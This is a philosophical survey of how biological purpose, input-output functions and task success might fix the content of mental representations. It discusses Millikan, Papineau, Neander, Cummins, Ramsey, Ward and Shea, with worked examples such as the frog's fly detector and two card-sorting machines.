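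To find the content of the splash, Millikan looks at past occasions when diving helped beavers survive, and so helped preserve the habit of diving at a splash. She then asks what had to be true of the world for diving to help in the usual way. Danger had to be nearby, so a splash means danger at that place and time. A splash is an error when there is no danger and the other beavers waste energy by diving. Splashes only had to coincide with danger often enough for diving in response to help beavers survive, whereas Dretske's strict notion of indicating would require them to guarantee danger.

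This also gives a different result for the bacteria. In the lecture notes *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"*, DeLancey explains that on Millikan's view the magnets represent the direction away from oxygen, because they help the bacterium by guiding it away from oxygen, and a magnetic field by itself would be of no use to it.

Millikan's theory can assign content to signals that have never occurred before. When honeybees return from a good flower patch, they dance, and the length and direction of part of the dance correspond to the distance and direction of the nectar. This general correspondence helped earlier bees, so even a dance for a spot no bee has ever visited gets its content from the same rule, and it is wrong if the nectar is somewhere else.

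### Papineau: the condition for success

David Papineau also began publishing a theory of this kind in 1984, but he started from desires. On his view, a desire's content is the effect it is supposed to produce, and a belief's content is the condition that guarantees that acting on it will satisfy the desire. If I want food and look in the fridge, the belief I act on is true if there is food in the fridge. But I also rely on beliefs about where the fridge is and whether I can open it, so Papineau applied the formula to whole sets of beliefs and compared different sets to work out what each belief contributes.

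Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, gives a more general version that also covers animals without desires. Suppose a user system whose purpose is to achieve an end *E* responds to a state *R* with behaviour *B*. Then *R* represents the condition *C* under which *B* will achieve *E*. If *R* occurs without *C*, *R* is false.

Papineau's main example is the vervet monkey, which has different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. Suppose nine out of ten eagle calls are responses to clouds or aeroplanes. It would then be hard for a theory based on correlation to explain why the call means "eagle". But looking up in response to the call helps the monkeys only when there is an eagle, so Papineau can say that the call means "eagle" and is usually false. Natural selection can preserve a system with so many false alarms because looking up needlessly does little harm, while missing an eagle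 may be fatal.

Critics object that false beliefs can be useful too. People who overrate their social standing may be more enterprising for it, in which case the belief has the purpose of encouraging them. Papineau answers that such a belief would have two purposes, and that only the purpose of guiding action towards current goals fixes its content. For example, someone who enters a popularity contest to win $100 needs to be right about how popular he is. This reply is reasonable, but it relies on the assumption that only one kind of purpose matters for content.

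### Neander: what the system should respond to

In the 2010s, Karen Neander developed a theory of content that again appeals to the causes of a state. In her sense, a system responds to something when that thing causes it to be in some state. A sensory state represents red if natural selection favoured the visual system for producing that state in response to red. The state is in error when something else causes it, as may happen in a colour illusion.

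Light from a red object reaches the eye before the brain reacts, so the system also responds to the light. Neander adds that the system responds to the light as a means of responding to the object, not the other way round, so the content is the object's colour. Her theory covers only sensory and perceptual states. A thought about tomorrow would need a different explanation, because tomorrow does not cause the thought.

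### What the frog's eye tells it

A frog shoots out its tongue at small, dark things that move past it, and usually gets a fly. Philosophers disagree about what the state that triggers its tongue represents. For Millikan, it represents frog food, because getting food is what the prey-catching system does for the frog. Papineau says it represents a flying insect. On Neander's theory, it represents something small, dark and moving, because the frog's visual system responds to those features. Under Dretske's 1986 requirement, the state would apparently have no definite content if the frog has only one fixed way of detecting flies.

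These answers disagree about when the frog makes a mistake. A healthy frog may snap at a speck of dirt or at an insect it can't digest, and a frog with certain kinds of brain damage will even snap at an experimenter's hand.

| Theory | The state represents | Speck of dirt | Indigestible insect | Hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Millikan | frog food | error | error | error |
| Papineau | a flying insect | error | correct | error |
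| Neander | something small, dark and moving | correct | correct | error |

All three can agree that ancestral frogs that snapped at small, dark, moving things caught flies, got nutrients from them and had more offspring. Fodor later imagined a pond where the flies are the only small, dark, moving things. In that pond, snapping at flies and snapping at small, dark, moving things are the same habit with the same benefits. The history of selection therefore gives no reason to say that the frog's detector is for detecting flies rather than small, dark, moving things, or the reverse.

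The problem remains even if some of the dark things are not flies, because natural selection favours a trait for a chain of effects. Neander illustrates this with antelopes whose blood comes to carry more oxygen. They can then live on higher ground, where they find richer grass, become healthier and have more young. Each effect helps the trait to spread. Similarly, the frog's detector spread because it responded to dark specks, because this response helped the frog catch flies, and because the flies were nourishing.

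We can't solve this by saying that the frog represents all of these things together. Artiga points out in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* that the content would then be something like "a black, small, nutritious, non-poisonous, fitness-enhancing fly", which no scientist would attribute to it. (He discusses dragonflies, which raise the same problem.) He thinks Millikan's theory rules out the pattern of light on the eye, since the light doesn't feed the animal. But he argues that it can't single out one property of the prey, such as being nutritious or being small, because each helps explain why catching the prey was useful.

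Neander replies that the frog's eye has no way of detecting nutrients, so natural selection can't have favoured it for a sensitivity it never had. She also argues that her answer fits vision science, in which researchers explain how an animal detects an object's visible features before it represents anything deeper.

Papineau instead asks which effect the prey-catching system itself is responsible for. That system has failed if the frog misses the fly, but if the frog catches the fly and can't swallow or digest it, the fault lies in the throat or stomach. So the system's own function is to catch flying insects, and the state that guides it represents a flying insect. Papineau had earlier thought that the content was indeterminate, because the state might equally belong to a larger system for filling the stomach. He now thinks that we identify the state only when we analyze the prey-catching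 system into its parts, since a coarser explanation of how the stomach gets filled needn't mention it.

Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu shows how these approaches differ. The kimu are imaginary animals that are at first colour-blind. A mutation gives some of them a state that occurs when they see red and makes them approach red things. These kimu climb hills at dawn to see the sunrise, and so escape the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley. On Millikan's theory, the state represents the absence of snorf. Yet these kimu will walk into a crowd of snorf to reach a red flag, and they might not recognise a snorf if they met one. Neander can say that the state represents red, which seems more natural.

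Papineau replies that we are imagining more than the story contains. If the kimu could also use their sense of red to find apples or avoid blood, he would agree that the state represents red. But if it only leads them away from predators, he sees nothing odd in saying that it represents safety.

Some philosophers accept that the frog's state has no single definite content. Dennett thinks such indeterminacy is harmless, and Millikan's *Reading Mother Nature's Mind* traces her disagreement with him to his view that we always have some freedom in how we interpret nature's purposes. If Dennett is right, purposes cannot free content from interpretation, because we have to interpret the purposes too. Millikan, Papineau and Neander all deny this, but they use different ideas about what content should explain to choose between descriptions of the frog's history. Papineau wants it to explain why behaviour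 succeeds, while Neander wants it to explain how vision works. This is the same sort of problem as Putnam's rock, because one history supports several accounts of what the frog's detector is supposed to do. It is a much smaller problem, though, since there are only a few descriptions to choose from.

### Swampman

Donald Davidson introduced a different challenge in 1987. He imagined that lightning destroys him in a swamp and that, by chance, other molecules form an exact copy of him. This Swampman walks home, greets Davidson's friends and writes philosophy papers. But he has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so none of his parts has a purpose that comes from selection or learning. On the theories above, his states therefore have no content, so he has no beliefs about Davidson's friends and doesn't even see them as people.

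Swampman is a direct test of whether an input-output function can fix content. He has the same input-output function and inner workings as Davidson. If Davidson's states have content and Swampman's do not, then even the two together do not fix content. Many people find it hard to believe that Swampman's states lack content, because nobody who met him could tell him from Davidson.

Millikan and Neander accept the result and argue that our intuition is mistaken. People once thought that whales were fish, and a good theory can correct us about representation as well. Papineau argues instead that Swampman is irrelevant. Chemists claim that water is H₂O, and imagining some other watery liquid doesn't refute them. Likewise, he claims that all actual representations depend on a history of selection, whatever may be true of imaginary ones. He concedes that the theory would be false if a Swampman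 turned up.

Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, argues that actual creatures raise the same difficulty. At some point, there was a first animal with a representation. Suppose a mutation gave her a new inner state that occurred when a certain predator was near and made her run away. She survived and passed it on. Her offspring's state has a short history of selection, so it can represent the predator. Hers has no such history, so it represents nothing, although it has the same causes and effects as theirs. Peters adds that gradual evolution doesn't avoid this, since some step must still have come first. The same must have happened for each new kind of representation, so there were many such animals.

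This seems a good answer to Papineau's claim that only imaginary creatures cause trouble. But the conclusion is easier to accept here than for Swampman, because it concerns one new state and not a whole mind. Peters notes that his reasoning extends to any purpose that depends on history. The first organ to pump blood did not yet have that purpose. Someone who can accept that about organs can probably accept it about inner states.

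Peters also mentions Graham Macdonald's worry that selection could not have favoured representing if the first state of each kind represented nothing. A defender could reply that selection favoured the state because it made animals run from predators, which it could do without yet having any content. But then having content played no part in the first animal's escape.

We could avoid both problems by dropping the history. Bence Nanay proposes that a trait's function is whatever would contribute to the animal's fitness, and on that view Swampman's states can have content from the start. But content might then change while everything inside the animal stays the same. Peters makes this point against Michael Tye's related suggestion that a creature without a history can acquire content by doing well in its surroundings. Imagine an animal that always runs from a harmless slithery creature. Its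 state wastes energy, so it isn't about that creature. If the slithery creatures then catch a disease that is deadly to the animal, running away becomes useful, and the state becomes about them.

### What purpose adds to an input-output function

The faulty four-input circuit's extra 1 can count as a mistake only against an outside standard, and a purpose supplies one. Likewise, the man who forgets to carry can be adding badly if he learned his method for the purpose of adding. Appealing to purpose improves on appealing to dispositions or causes, and it doesn't require errors to be rare.

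Purposes also apply to cases that have never come up, as the bee's dance shows. But they solve the extrapolation problem only if selection favoured one rule over others that agree with it so far. Earlier bees made finitely many flights, and we could invent a quus-like rule that fits all of them but gives a different answer for the next one. Artiga considers a similar worry, that a state might represent "mosquito or pellet" when no pellets were around during its evolution. Following Kim Sterelny, he says that distinguishing natural properties from such artificial ones is a problem for all of philosophy, so it is unfair to hold it against theories of content in particular. That may be fair, but it means that a theory based on purpose needs something like David Lewis's appeal to naturalness in addition to a record of past successes.

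We also learn little about a system's inner states from knowing the purpose of the whole system. Engineers could build each of the rival four-input circuits for the same purpose, and the circuits' inner states would still represent different things. To say what each state represents, we need to know what the parts are for and how they work together.

Having a purpose isn't enough for representing anything, either. Hearts are for pumping blood and can fail at it, yet a heartbeat isn't about anything. This is why Millikan's theory also requires a producer and a user. Artiga, in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, states the condition precisely. A state *R* represents a situation *S* if:

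- the producer has the purpose of helping the user by making *R* when *S* holds;
- the user has the purpose of bringing about some effect, and the simplest explanation of how earlier users of its kind managed this has to mention *S*.

In the salamander he describes, one mechanism detects the smell of snakes and produces an inner signal, and another responds by reducing the search for food. Staying still was useful only when a predator was around, so the signal means that a predator is around. A heart seems to fail this test because the kidneys need the blood itself, not some further situation that the blood is supposed to accompany.

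Many things still meet this condition. The pineal gland releases the hormone melatonin mainly in the dark, and other parts of the body use it to adjust to the night, so melatonin would seem to represent that it is night. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Millikan's theory arguably implies that every living thing has representations. Tyler Burge objects that attributing representations to plants and bacteria adds nothing to what biologists can already explain. William Ramsey makes a related complaint about simple detectors.

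Artiga defends the generous view, but others have proposed stricter conditions. Peter Schulte would require the producer of a sensory representation to have a constancy mechanism, which lets an animal register an object's real size or colour as the distance or light changes. Patrick Butlin would instead require the representation's user to be more complex, with one process that generates behaviour and another that fits it to the surroundings. Both conditions concern how the system works inside, so we couldn't tell that a system meets them from its purpose alone or its input-output function alone.

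## Representation as an interpreted function, and the objection that everything represents: 1989 to 2026

Theories based on purpose make content depend on the past. This is awkward for psychologists who explain thinking as computation, because what a system computes seems to depend on how it is organised now, however it came to be that way. Cummins (1989), in *Interpretational Semantics*, rejected purpose-based theories partly for this reason. He asked what computational psychology needs "representation" to mean, which he considered a separate question from what gives people's thoughts their content. He started with the adding machine because everybody agrees on how one works.

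### How an adding machine adds

Somebody presses "clear", "2", "plus", "3" and "equals" on an adding machine, and the display shows "5". The wiring links each sequence of presses to a display, so Cummins says that the machine *satisfies* a function from button presses to displays. It can't satisfy addition, because addition relates numbers, not physical events. Instead, the machine *instantiates* addition. This amounts to meeting the condition that Egan later gave for computing addition, which is that presses that we interpret as *n* and *m* normally cause a display that we interpret as *n* + *m*.

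Cummins compares an interpreted adding machine to London's Tower Bridge. The lower span runs from button presses to displays, the upper span runs from pairs of numbers to their sums, and the interpretation forms the towers that connect the two spans. We get the same number whether we interpret the button presses and add the numbers ourselves or let the machine run and interpret its display.

Cummins thinks it is more accurate to say that an adding machine's states represent numbers because it adds, rather than the other way round. If somebody mislabelled the buttons and crossed the wires to the display, the shape "5" would still mean five to us, but in the machine it might stand for eight. We could find out by trying different interpretations until the results came out as sums. An archaeologist who dug up the machine and knew only that it was an adding machine would have to do the same. On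 this account, what a display represents in the machine doesn't depend on its shape or on what the designer intended.

This comes close to the strong claim that the input-output function alone fixes content. It also makes representation a matter of degree. Suppose a programmer writes a bridge program and intends one of its data structures to represent the opponent's hand. If the program plays hopelessly, Cummins says the data structure doesn't represent the hand, whatever she called it. If the program plays well apart from a few lapses, the data structure represents the hand but sometimes misrepresents it. She may be able to turn a failed representation into a successful one by correcting only the steps that use the data structure.

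One machine can also represent different things relative to different functions. The faulty four-input circuit, for example, computes its own table perfectly but performs the matching task imperfectly. Cummins would accept both descriptions, since an explanation of how a machine does one task is just as good if the machine also fits another description. So he too would need an outside standard to call the circuit's extra 1 a mistake.

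### Interpretations that do the work themselves

If any interpretation were allowed, an adding machine could count as doing almost anything. Suppose someone claims that an adding machine multiplies. When we enter 2 and 2, the display shows "4", and he interprets this as 4. When we enter 1 and 3, the display shows "4" again, but now he has to interpret it as 3. He can keep this up only by ignoring the display and working out each product from the buttons we pressed. Cummins calls this cheating, because the man is doing the multiplication himself.

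Cummins therefore requires a "direct" interpretation, one in which the system, not the interpreter, does the computing. He admits that he can't define directness. Banning difficult interpretations would wrongly exclude a machine that adds in base 3, because most of us find reading numbers in base 3 about as hard as adding. Banning interpretations that require calculation wouldn't be enough, because the interpreter could look up each product in a huge table. Cummins assumes that a good definition exists, because the usual explanation of adding machines is correct and depends on one. He may be right, but without that definition we can't use his account to decide which interpretations to exclude.

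Some strange interpretations are easy to construct. Suppose a function matches addition, except that its value is Richard Nixon whenever the sum would be 5. If we interpret the display "5" as Nixon and leave everything else unchanged, the machine computes this function. Cummins replies that the function is cooked up, and that "5" doesn't track anything that happens to Nixon. But he has no general account of which functions are cooked up, so he faces the same difficulty as anyone who tries to rule out quus.

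Cummins also doubted that purposes could narrow the choice of interpretation. Suppose a robot picks up rubbish. We could interpret its inner states as representing the positions of pieces of rubbish, or numbers related to each other in the same way. Both interpretations apply to the same physical states, so any process that selected those states would favour neither. But Millikan could reply that the robot's past successes depended on where the rubbish was, and that no explanation of them needs to mention the numbers. Purposes therefore seem to help more than Cummins allows.

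### Egan's two kinds of content

In *How to think about mental content* (2014), Egan distinguishes the mathematical content of a computational theory from its cognitive content. The mathematical content comes from the function the system computes. If a circuit subtracts, its states stand for the numbers it subtracts and their difference. The cognitive content is what we would ordinarily say the states are about, such as hands, cups or edges. Egan treats it as a gloss that helps us see how the computation contributes to something the creature can do. She develops this view in her later book, *Deflating Mental Representation*.

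Suppose part of the brain helps guide a hand to a cup. It receives signals that we interpret as the cup's position, (30, 40), and the hand's position, (10, 25), and produces signals that we interpret as (20, 15). Mathematically, it has subtracted one pair of numbers from another. The gloss is that the hand has to move 20 centimetres to the right and 15 centimetres up. An identical circuit could do the same subtraction in a device that moves a cursor across a screen. Its mathematical content would be the same, but the gloss would mention the cursor.

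On this approach, both sides of the dispute about the frog can be right, because they give different glosses for different purposes. A biologist who wants to know how frogs stay fed can say that the frog's state represents food, while a neuroscientist who studies the frog's eye can say that the same state represents something small, dark and moving.

The input-output function fixes only part of this content. Even the mathematical content can be relabelled, just as the same gate can count as AND or OR. The gloss also depends on the system's surroundings and on what the theorist wants to explain. That seems acceptable for a theorist's description of a circuit, but for a rat's memory it raises the same worry as Curtis-Trudel's labelling schemes.

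### The argument that every regular process represents

Critics of this approach can argue as follows. A function's "arguments" are the things it takes in, and its "values" are the results.

1. Some mathematical function describes how any regular process gets from its inputs to its outputs.
2. We can read the inputs and outputs of the process as standing for that function's arguments and values.
3. If we can read them in this way, they represent those arguments and values.
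4. So every regular process represents something.

The third premise is distinct from the second because being able to read something as a representation is different from its being one. Most replies to the argument depend on that difference, but the third premise is easy to leave out because it sounds like the second. Cummins comes close to accepting the third premise when he says that a suitable interpretation is enough for the machine's states to represent numbers.

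Suppose a rock rolls from rest down an even slope, and its speed increases by 2 metres per second every second. It has rolled 1 metre after one second, 4 after two, and 9 after three. If we take the number of seconds as the input and the number of metres as the output, the rock squares numbers. Unlike Putnam's theorem, this example doesn't need strange groupings of states. Asking what the rock would have done in other circumstances doesn't rule the example out, since it would have rolled 25 metres after five seconds. Requiring a direct interpretation doesn't rule it out either, because reading "9 metres" as 9 is about as direct as an interpretation can be.

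Perhaps the rock doesn't count because it doesn't compute. Cummins would surely deny that it computes squares, but his definition of computing doesn't make it clear why. He says that a set mousetrap satisfies a function from trippings to snappings without computing it, and that planets stay in their orbits without computing them. For him, computing means executing a program, which consists of simple steps that cause one another in the right order. The rock also seems to go through steps, rolling 1 metre in the first second, 3 in the second, 5 in the third and 7 in the fourth. This matches a program that correctly calculates squares by adding the next odd number to a running total. The rock's position holds the running total, and its speed determines how far it rolls in the next second.

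A climber's blood seems a more plausible example of representation, although nothing in her body uses its oxygen level to measure altitude. Suppose that 97% of her haemoglobin carries oxygen at sea level, 90% at 3,000 metres and 80% at 5,000 metres. A function maps her altitude to these percentages, so the argument implies that her blood represents numbers. One might also say that it represents altitude, since a doctor who measured it could estimate how high she had climbed. But her organs respond to low oxygen because they need oxygen, whether or not anyone can infer her altitude from the level.

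Cummins and Egan can both reply that an interpretation matters only if it helps explain how a system does something. The idea of addition explains how a shopkeeper's machine produces the right total. But gravity and the slope fully explain where the rock ends up, so calling the rock a squaring device adds nothing. Egan can use this reply to reject the third premise. Cummins seems closer to accepting the conclusion, since he admits that his account makes it easy for things to have representational contents. He thinks the extra contents do no harm because they don't spoil good explanations.

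A problem with this reply is that the rock could start to represent squares if somebody used it to work them out. That doesn't seem so strange for a rock, but nobody uses a rat's brain from outside. A defender can say that the rat finds food no matter who is trying to explain it, so its ability doesn't depend on our interests. That helps to show that there is something to explain, but several interpretations might explain the same ability, and the input-output function alone doesn't determine which one is correct.

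### Mirroring a relation in the world

Oron Shagrir adds that the relation between a computing system's inputs and outputs must mirror a relation between the things they represent. One of his examples is the neural integrator, a network in the brainstem that helps hold the eyes steady. It receives signals for how fast the eye should move and produces signals for where the eye should be.

Suppose the eye is pointing straight ahead and an input signal specifies a right turn at 10 degrees per second for half a second. The eye should end up 5 degrees to the right. Suppose also that the output cells fire 100 times per second when the eye points straight ahead, and four more times per second for each degree to the right. Their rate should rise to 120 and stay there after the input stops, because the eye needs a continuing signal to hold its new position. If the next input specifies a left turn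 at 20 degrees per second for a tenth of a second, the eye should move back 2 degrees and the rate should fall to 112.

The cells integrate their input, meaning they add it up over time. Position is also the integral of velocity, so the relation between the signals mirrors the relation between the eye's velocity and its position. This gives us a reason to describe the cells as integrating rather than as computing another function we could get by relabelling their states. If the integrator is damaged, the eyes tend to drift back towards the centre because the signal that should hold them in place fades.

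But mirroring is too common to be enough for representation. The rolling rock's position is also the integral of its velocity. If a cart rolls beside it at the same speed, the relation between the rock's velocity and position mirrors the same relation in the cart, but the rock doesn't represent the cart. The integrator differs because its signals help to control the eye. Shagrir can exclude the rock because he thinks computing already involves representation, so the inputs and outputs must be about something before we ask whether the system mirrors anything. He therefore rejects the third premise and denies that the input-output function fixes content by itself. However, we still need to explain how the inputs and outputs came to be about velocity and position.

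### Ramsey's job description challenge

Ramsey (2007), in *Representation Reconsidered*, asked what a state has to do inside a system to serve as a representation, a question that arises even when we know what the state's content would be. He called this the job description challenge. In the opening chapter, *Demands on a representational theory*, he compares it to a biologist's claim that some structure in an organism is a pump. A pump has to move something from one place to another. If the structure only absorbs a chemical, it is a sponge, and calling it a pump doesn't explain anything about how it works.

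Ramsey uses a compass to distinguish the question of what makes something a representation from the question of what fixes its content. The needle's position is about magnetic north because it depends reliably on magnetic north. It serves as a representation because people use it to find their way. Someone could understand the magnetism perfectly without knowing that people use compasses to navigate. Most philosophers had concentrated on how states get their content, and Ramsey thought this left the question of what makes them representations largely unanswered.

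The challenge is difficult because a person normally reads a compass or a map, and there is no such person inside the brain. If we put a reader there, we have to explain how it understands what it reads. But if we require only that one thing depend on another, we find representations nearly everywhere. Allen Newell, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, proposed in 1980 that one thing designates another, relative to a process, if the process's behaviour depends on the second thing when it takes the first as input. Ramsey points out that the way his body digests a cold beer depends on what he has already eaten, so on Newell's definition the beer would designate his lunch.

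### Subtasks and detectors

Ramsey thinks that the inputs and outputs of subtasks meet his challenge. Suppose a machine multiplies 4 by 3 by adding 4 three times. Its adder produces 4, then 8, then 12. The explanation that the machine multiplies by repeated addition only makes sense if the adder's input and output signals stand for numbers. Sprevak (2011) explains the general argument in *Review of Representation Reconsidered*. People turn one representation into another, as when they hear a question and speak an answer. Computational psychology explains this by breaking it into smaller computations, each of which needs representations as its own inputs and outputs.

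The blog post *Ramsey Reconsiders Representation* calls this "interpreted input-output decomposition". The decomposition extends Cummins's picture by adding smaller bridges inside the large one. It excludes the rolling rock because the rock's journey, though divisible into steps, doesn't start with a question and end with an answer.

This is a better position than the middle claim, but it needs more than an input-output function. Ramsey starts from outer inputs and outputs that already have meanings, then relies on the subtasks the system actually performs. Another machine could compute 4 times 3 by adding 3 four times, so its adder would produce 3, 6, 9 and 12. Both machines have the same input-output function, but only one has an inner state that stands for 8.

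Ramsey also accepts inner models, whose parts stand in for parts of the world, but he rejects what he calls receptors, states that reliably respond to some condition. Neuroscientists often say that a cell in the visual cortex represents an edge because edges make it fire. Ramsey thinks this shows only that the cell is a relay. A gun's firing pin moves when somebody pulls the trigger, and gunmakers put it there for that reason. It therefore appears to meet Dretske's conditions, including the one about purpose, but nobody thinks it represents the trigger. Sprevak adds Ramsey's example of a spark plug, which links the accelerator pedal to the drive shaft without representing the pedal.

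Sprevak agrees that something can meet Dretske's conditions without representing anything, but he denies that edge detectors are just like firing pins. An animal uses the detectors' activity to work out what is around it, and we explain its success by saying that the activity stands for edges. This seems right, and Ramsey's own account of subtasks supports it. If one stage of vision finds edges and the next uses them to find the outlines of objects, the edge signals are the output of one subtask and the input of another. So a detector can represent something, though being a detector isn't enough on its own.

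*Representation Re-construed* defends neuroscientists in a different way. It agrees that a firing pin doesn't represent the trigger and that rusting iron doesn't represent water and oxygen, but it doubts that scientists use such a simple notion of representation. Robert Rupert rejects more of Ramsey's argument. According to Ward's *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge* (2026), Rupert argued in 2018 that a scientific notion of representation doesn't have to match our ordinary one, and that detectors can represent things when they belong to a cognitive system.

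Ramsey has a fair answer to the point about ordinary language. Suppose somebody proposes a representational theory of disease in which "representations" means viruses and bacteria. The theory may explain diseases very well, but calling viruses and bacteria representations adds nothing to the explanation. A scientific notion of representation can differ from the ordinary one, but it has to keep enough of the ordinary meaning for us to understand what the word adds, including the possibility that a representation is wrong.

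### Accepting that representation is common

Artiga (2016), in *Liberal Representationalism*, thinks many simple detectors represent. During the mating season, a male stickleback attacks other fish with red bellies, which are usually rival males. Seeing a red belly produces a state in the attacker's brain that triggers the attack. One mechanism has the purpose of producing this state, and another has the purpose of responding to it. On Artiga's view, that makes the state a representation, even though the process is simple and automatic.

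Burge and Michael Rescorla's objection that talk of representation adds nothing applies here too, since causes and biological functions seem to explain the attack completely. Artiga replies that the objection assumes this explanation competes with one that appeals to representation. If being a representation simply consists in having the right causes and functions, explaining the attack by those causes and functions can't show that there is no representation. Similarly, explaining why ice floats by describing how H₂O molecules arrange themselves doesn't show that water is irrelevant.

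This is a good reply to the claim that a causal explanation leaves no room for representation. But it assumes that Artiga has correctly identified what representation consists in, which Ramsey doubts. Artiga accepts that representations in general have to be useful in explanations, and denies only that every representation has to give a better explanation than its causes do.

Artiga's view is liberal, but it doesn't imply that everything represents. A rolling rock has no part whose purpose is to send or respond to a signal, so he also rejects the third premise. The firing pin is a less clear case because it has a purpose. His more detailed condition might exclude it, since we can explain how the pin sets off the cartridge without mentioning the trigger.

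The climber's lungs are supposed to keep oxygen in her blood high, not to lower it at altitude as a signal, so on Artiga's view the drop in oxygen isn't a representation. But when oxygen is low, her kidneys release a hormone that makes her bone marrow produce more red blood cells, and on his view that hormone could well represent low oxygen. If we accept his position, we have to accept many representations like this, in bodies as well as brains. An input-output function wouldn't be enough to find them, because they depend on which parts send and use the signals and what those parts are for.

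### Ward's condition for states that direct action

Most of these examples concern states that carry information about the world. Ward is interested in directive states, such as intentions, which shape what a system does. Blueprints and assembly instructions are everyday examples of representations that direct. She argues that the usual answers to Ramsey's challenge don't clearly apply to directive states, since an intention to buy bread doesn't track any bread that is already there.

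Ramsey worries about counting every detector as a representation, and Ward has the same worry about triggers, which are states that reliably bring about one specific behaviour. A nerve cell in the spinal cord makes a muscle contract when it fires, but Ward doesn't think it represents the command "contract". Similarly, the heart moves nutrients around the body without telling the blood to carry them.

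She proposes that a directive state represents an outcome only if it can help bring about that outcome through different behaviours. Suppose a state in a monkey's premotor cortex, a region that helps prepare movements, leads the monkey to grasp things. If an object is slippery or the hand starts somewhere else, the same state leads to different finger movements, and the monkey still grasps the object. Saying that the state represents grasping explains why the outcome stays the same while the movements vary. The monkey doesn't have to vary its movements, as long as it would if it needed to.

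A rock on a hillside seems to pass part of this test, because it may reach the bottom of the valley by rolling, sliding or bouncing, depending on what is in its way. But Ward also requires the state to make a specific contribution, so that small changes in the state would produce corresponding changes in the outcome. This is why brain states that help a person keep her balance don't represent throwing a ball, even though she needs balance to throw one. Making the rock slightly heavier wouldn't give it a slightly different destination, so its weight doesn't represent the bottom of the valley.

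Ward recognises that a lot depends on what we count as different behaviours. If a heart that beats 80 times a minute is doing something different from one that beats 90 times, the heart can circulate nutrients in more than one way and would seem to represent after all. She suggests that which differences matter might depend on the purpose of the explanation, but admits that whether a state represents would then depend on context. She also considers counting behaviours as different when the system that uses the state treats them as different, but thinks this might be circular.

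Ward accepts that her condition would exclude many states that neuroscientists describe as representing commands or goals, and she thinks the field needs stricter criteria. Artiga had already questioned whether being separable from particular behaviours has anything to do with representing. Ward answers that separability shows what we gain by mentioning content, since simple causes can explain a state that always produces the same behaviour. Artiga would presumably reply that a causal explanation doesn't rule out a representational one. Ward has a good reason to distinguish states that always produce the same behaviour from those that don't, but it is less clear that the former represent nothing.

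Ward rejects the third premise for directive states and denies that the input-output function fixes what they represent. Suppose a robot has an inner state that leads it to a cup around whatever obstacles it meets. A second robot could make exactly the same movements by looking each one up in a stored list, but it would have no single state that meets her condition.

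## Task success and the relations that explain it: Shea's 2018 account and its critics

Ward's condition separates a robot that finds a cup using an inner state from one that makes the same movements by looking them up in a list. Shea has a more general way to separate them. He starts with a task that a system performs successfully, looks for internal states that are related to things in the world, and asks which of these relations explain the success. His theory covers relatively simple states, such as those that guide a reaching hand or track a rat's location, and he leaves beliefs, desires and conscious states to other theories.

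### What counts as a task

A task function, in Shea's sense, is an outcome that a system produces robustly and whose history explains why the system produces it now. A rat reaches food robustly if it gets there from different starting points and by whatever route is open. The history may be that its ancestors left more offspring because they found food, that it learned from rewards, or that finding food has kept this particular rat alive. Deliberate design can also give a system a task function, but, as with Dretske's doorbell, design can't explain where content originally comes from.

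Robustness excludes the rifle. Its firing pin has a purpose, but each step from the trigger to the bullet is caused by the one before, and listing those causes explains everything the rifle does. When a rat reaches the same food through many different movements, a list of causes would leave out what the movements have in common.

Shea also has to limit which histories can give a system a task. A leaking gas hose might go on leaking because the gas poisons everybody who comes to mend it, but nobody thinks the hose has a task. So he accepts only selection, learning from feedback, and the survival of organisms.

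### From correlation to content

One of Shea's examples is a small device that moves along a line until it reaches a power source. Suppose the source is at 80 centimetres and the device is at 30. An inner register *r* holds the value 30, and another register *t* has held the value 80 since an earlier recharge set it. The device subtracts *r* from *t* and drives its wheels at a speed that depends on the difference. As it moves, the difference falls from 50 to 0, and it stops at the source.

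Here *r* correlates with the device's position, *t* with the source's location, and the difference between them with the distance still to go. Together, these correlations explain how the device reaches the source from anywhere on the line, so on Shea's account they give the states their contents. If a fault always adds 10 to *r*, the device stops at 70, and we can explain this by saying that *r* misrepresents the device's position.

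If a lamp shines from one end of the bench, the register *r* also correlates with the brightness of the light. But brightness helps explain how the device reaches the source only because brightness correlates with position. Shea therefore requires the explanation to be unmediated, meaning that it must not depend on a further correlation between the condition we mention and some other condition. This rules out both brightness and the activity of the sensors that feed *r*.

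A correlation also has to hold for the same reason in every case where the system relies on it. Suppose a woman falls ill after eating meat of a certain green, which is a sign of bacteria, and then avoids leaves of the same green. If that colour happens to be a sign of poison in leaves, she is right about them only by accident. By contrast, someone who has learned to date trees by their rings can date a tree with 42 rings even if they have never seen a tree with that number before, because the same process produces every ring.

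This partly solves the extrapolation problem, since a quus-like rule would need one reason for the old cases and another for the new ones. But we have to know what counts as the same reason. Shea relies on the fact that causal explanations don't usually mention artificial or disjunctive properties, and says that a general account of which properties they can mention is beyond the scope of his book. He therefore still needs something like Lewis's natural properties, though he can reasonably say that every science needs them too.

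### Two machines with the same table

Two hypothetical machines sort cards. Each card has four squares in a row, each black or white. A card belongs in the left tray if an even number of its squares are black, and in the right tray otherwise. Both machines have learned from feedback to sort the cards correctly, in bright or dim light and however the cards are lying, so they have the same task function.

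Machine A stores whether the first two squares match, then checks whether the last two match, and sends the card left if the two results agree. Machine B stores whether the first and third squares match, and compares this result with the result for the second and fourth. We saw earlier that these methods give the same answer for all 16 cards.

| Card | State stored by A | State stored by B | Tray |
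|---|---|---|---|
| white, white, black, black | match | no match | left |
| white, black, white, black | no match | match | left |
| white, white, white, black | match | match | right |
| black, white, white, white | no match | no match | right |

If all 16 cards are equally common, A stores "match" for 8 of them. The first two squares match on all 8, but the first and third match on only half of them, as in the whole pack. A's stored state therefore carries no information about whether the first and third squares match. Likewise, B's stored state carries no information about whether the first two match.

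A's stored state also carries no information by itself about which tray is correct, because 4 of those 8 cards belong on the left and 4 on the right. It helps A sort the cards only in combination with the result for the last two squares. To explain how A succeeds, we have to mention that its stored state correlates with a match between the first two squares, whereas for B we have to mention the first and third squares. So on Shea's account the two stored states have different contents, although the machines have the same input-output function and task.

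The account also deals with the other rival devices. If we reverse A's inner signals, so that a high voltage occurs when two squares differ, the high voltage represents a difference. A machine that looks up each card in a list has no state with either content. If a machine registers whether the first two squares match but never uses the result, that correlation doesn't help explain the machine's success, so it doesn't give the state content.

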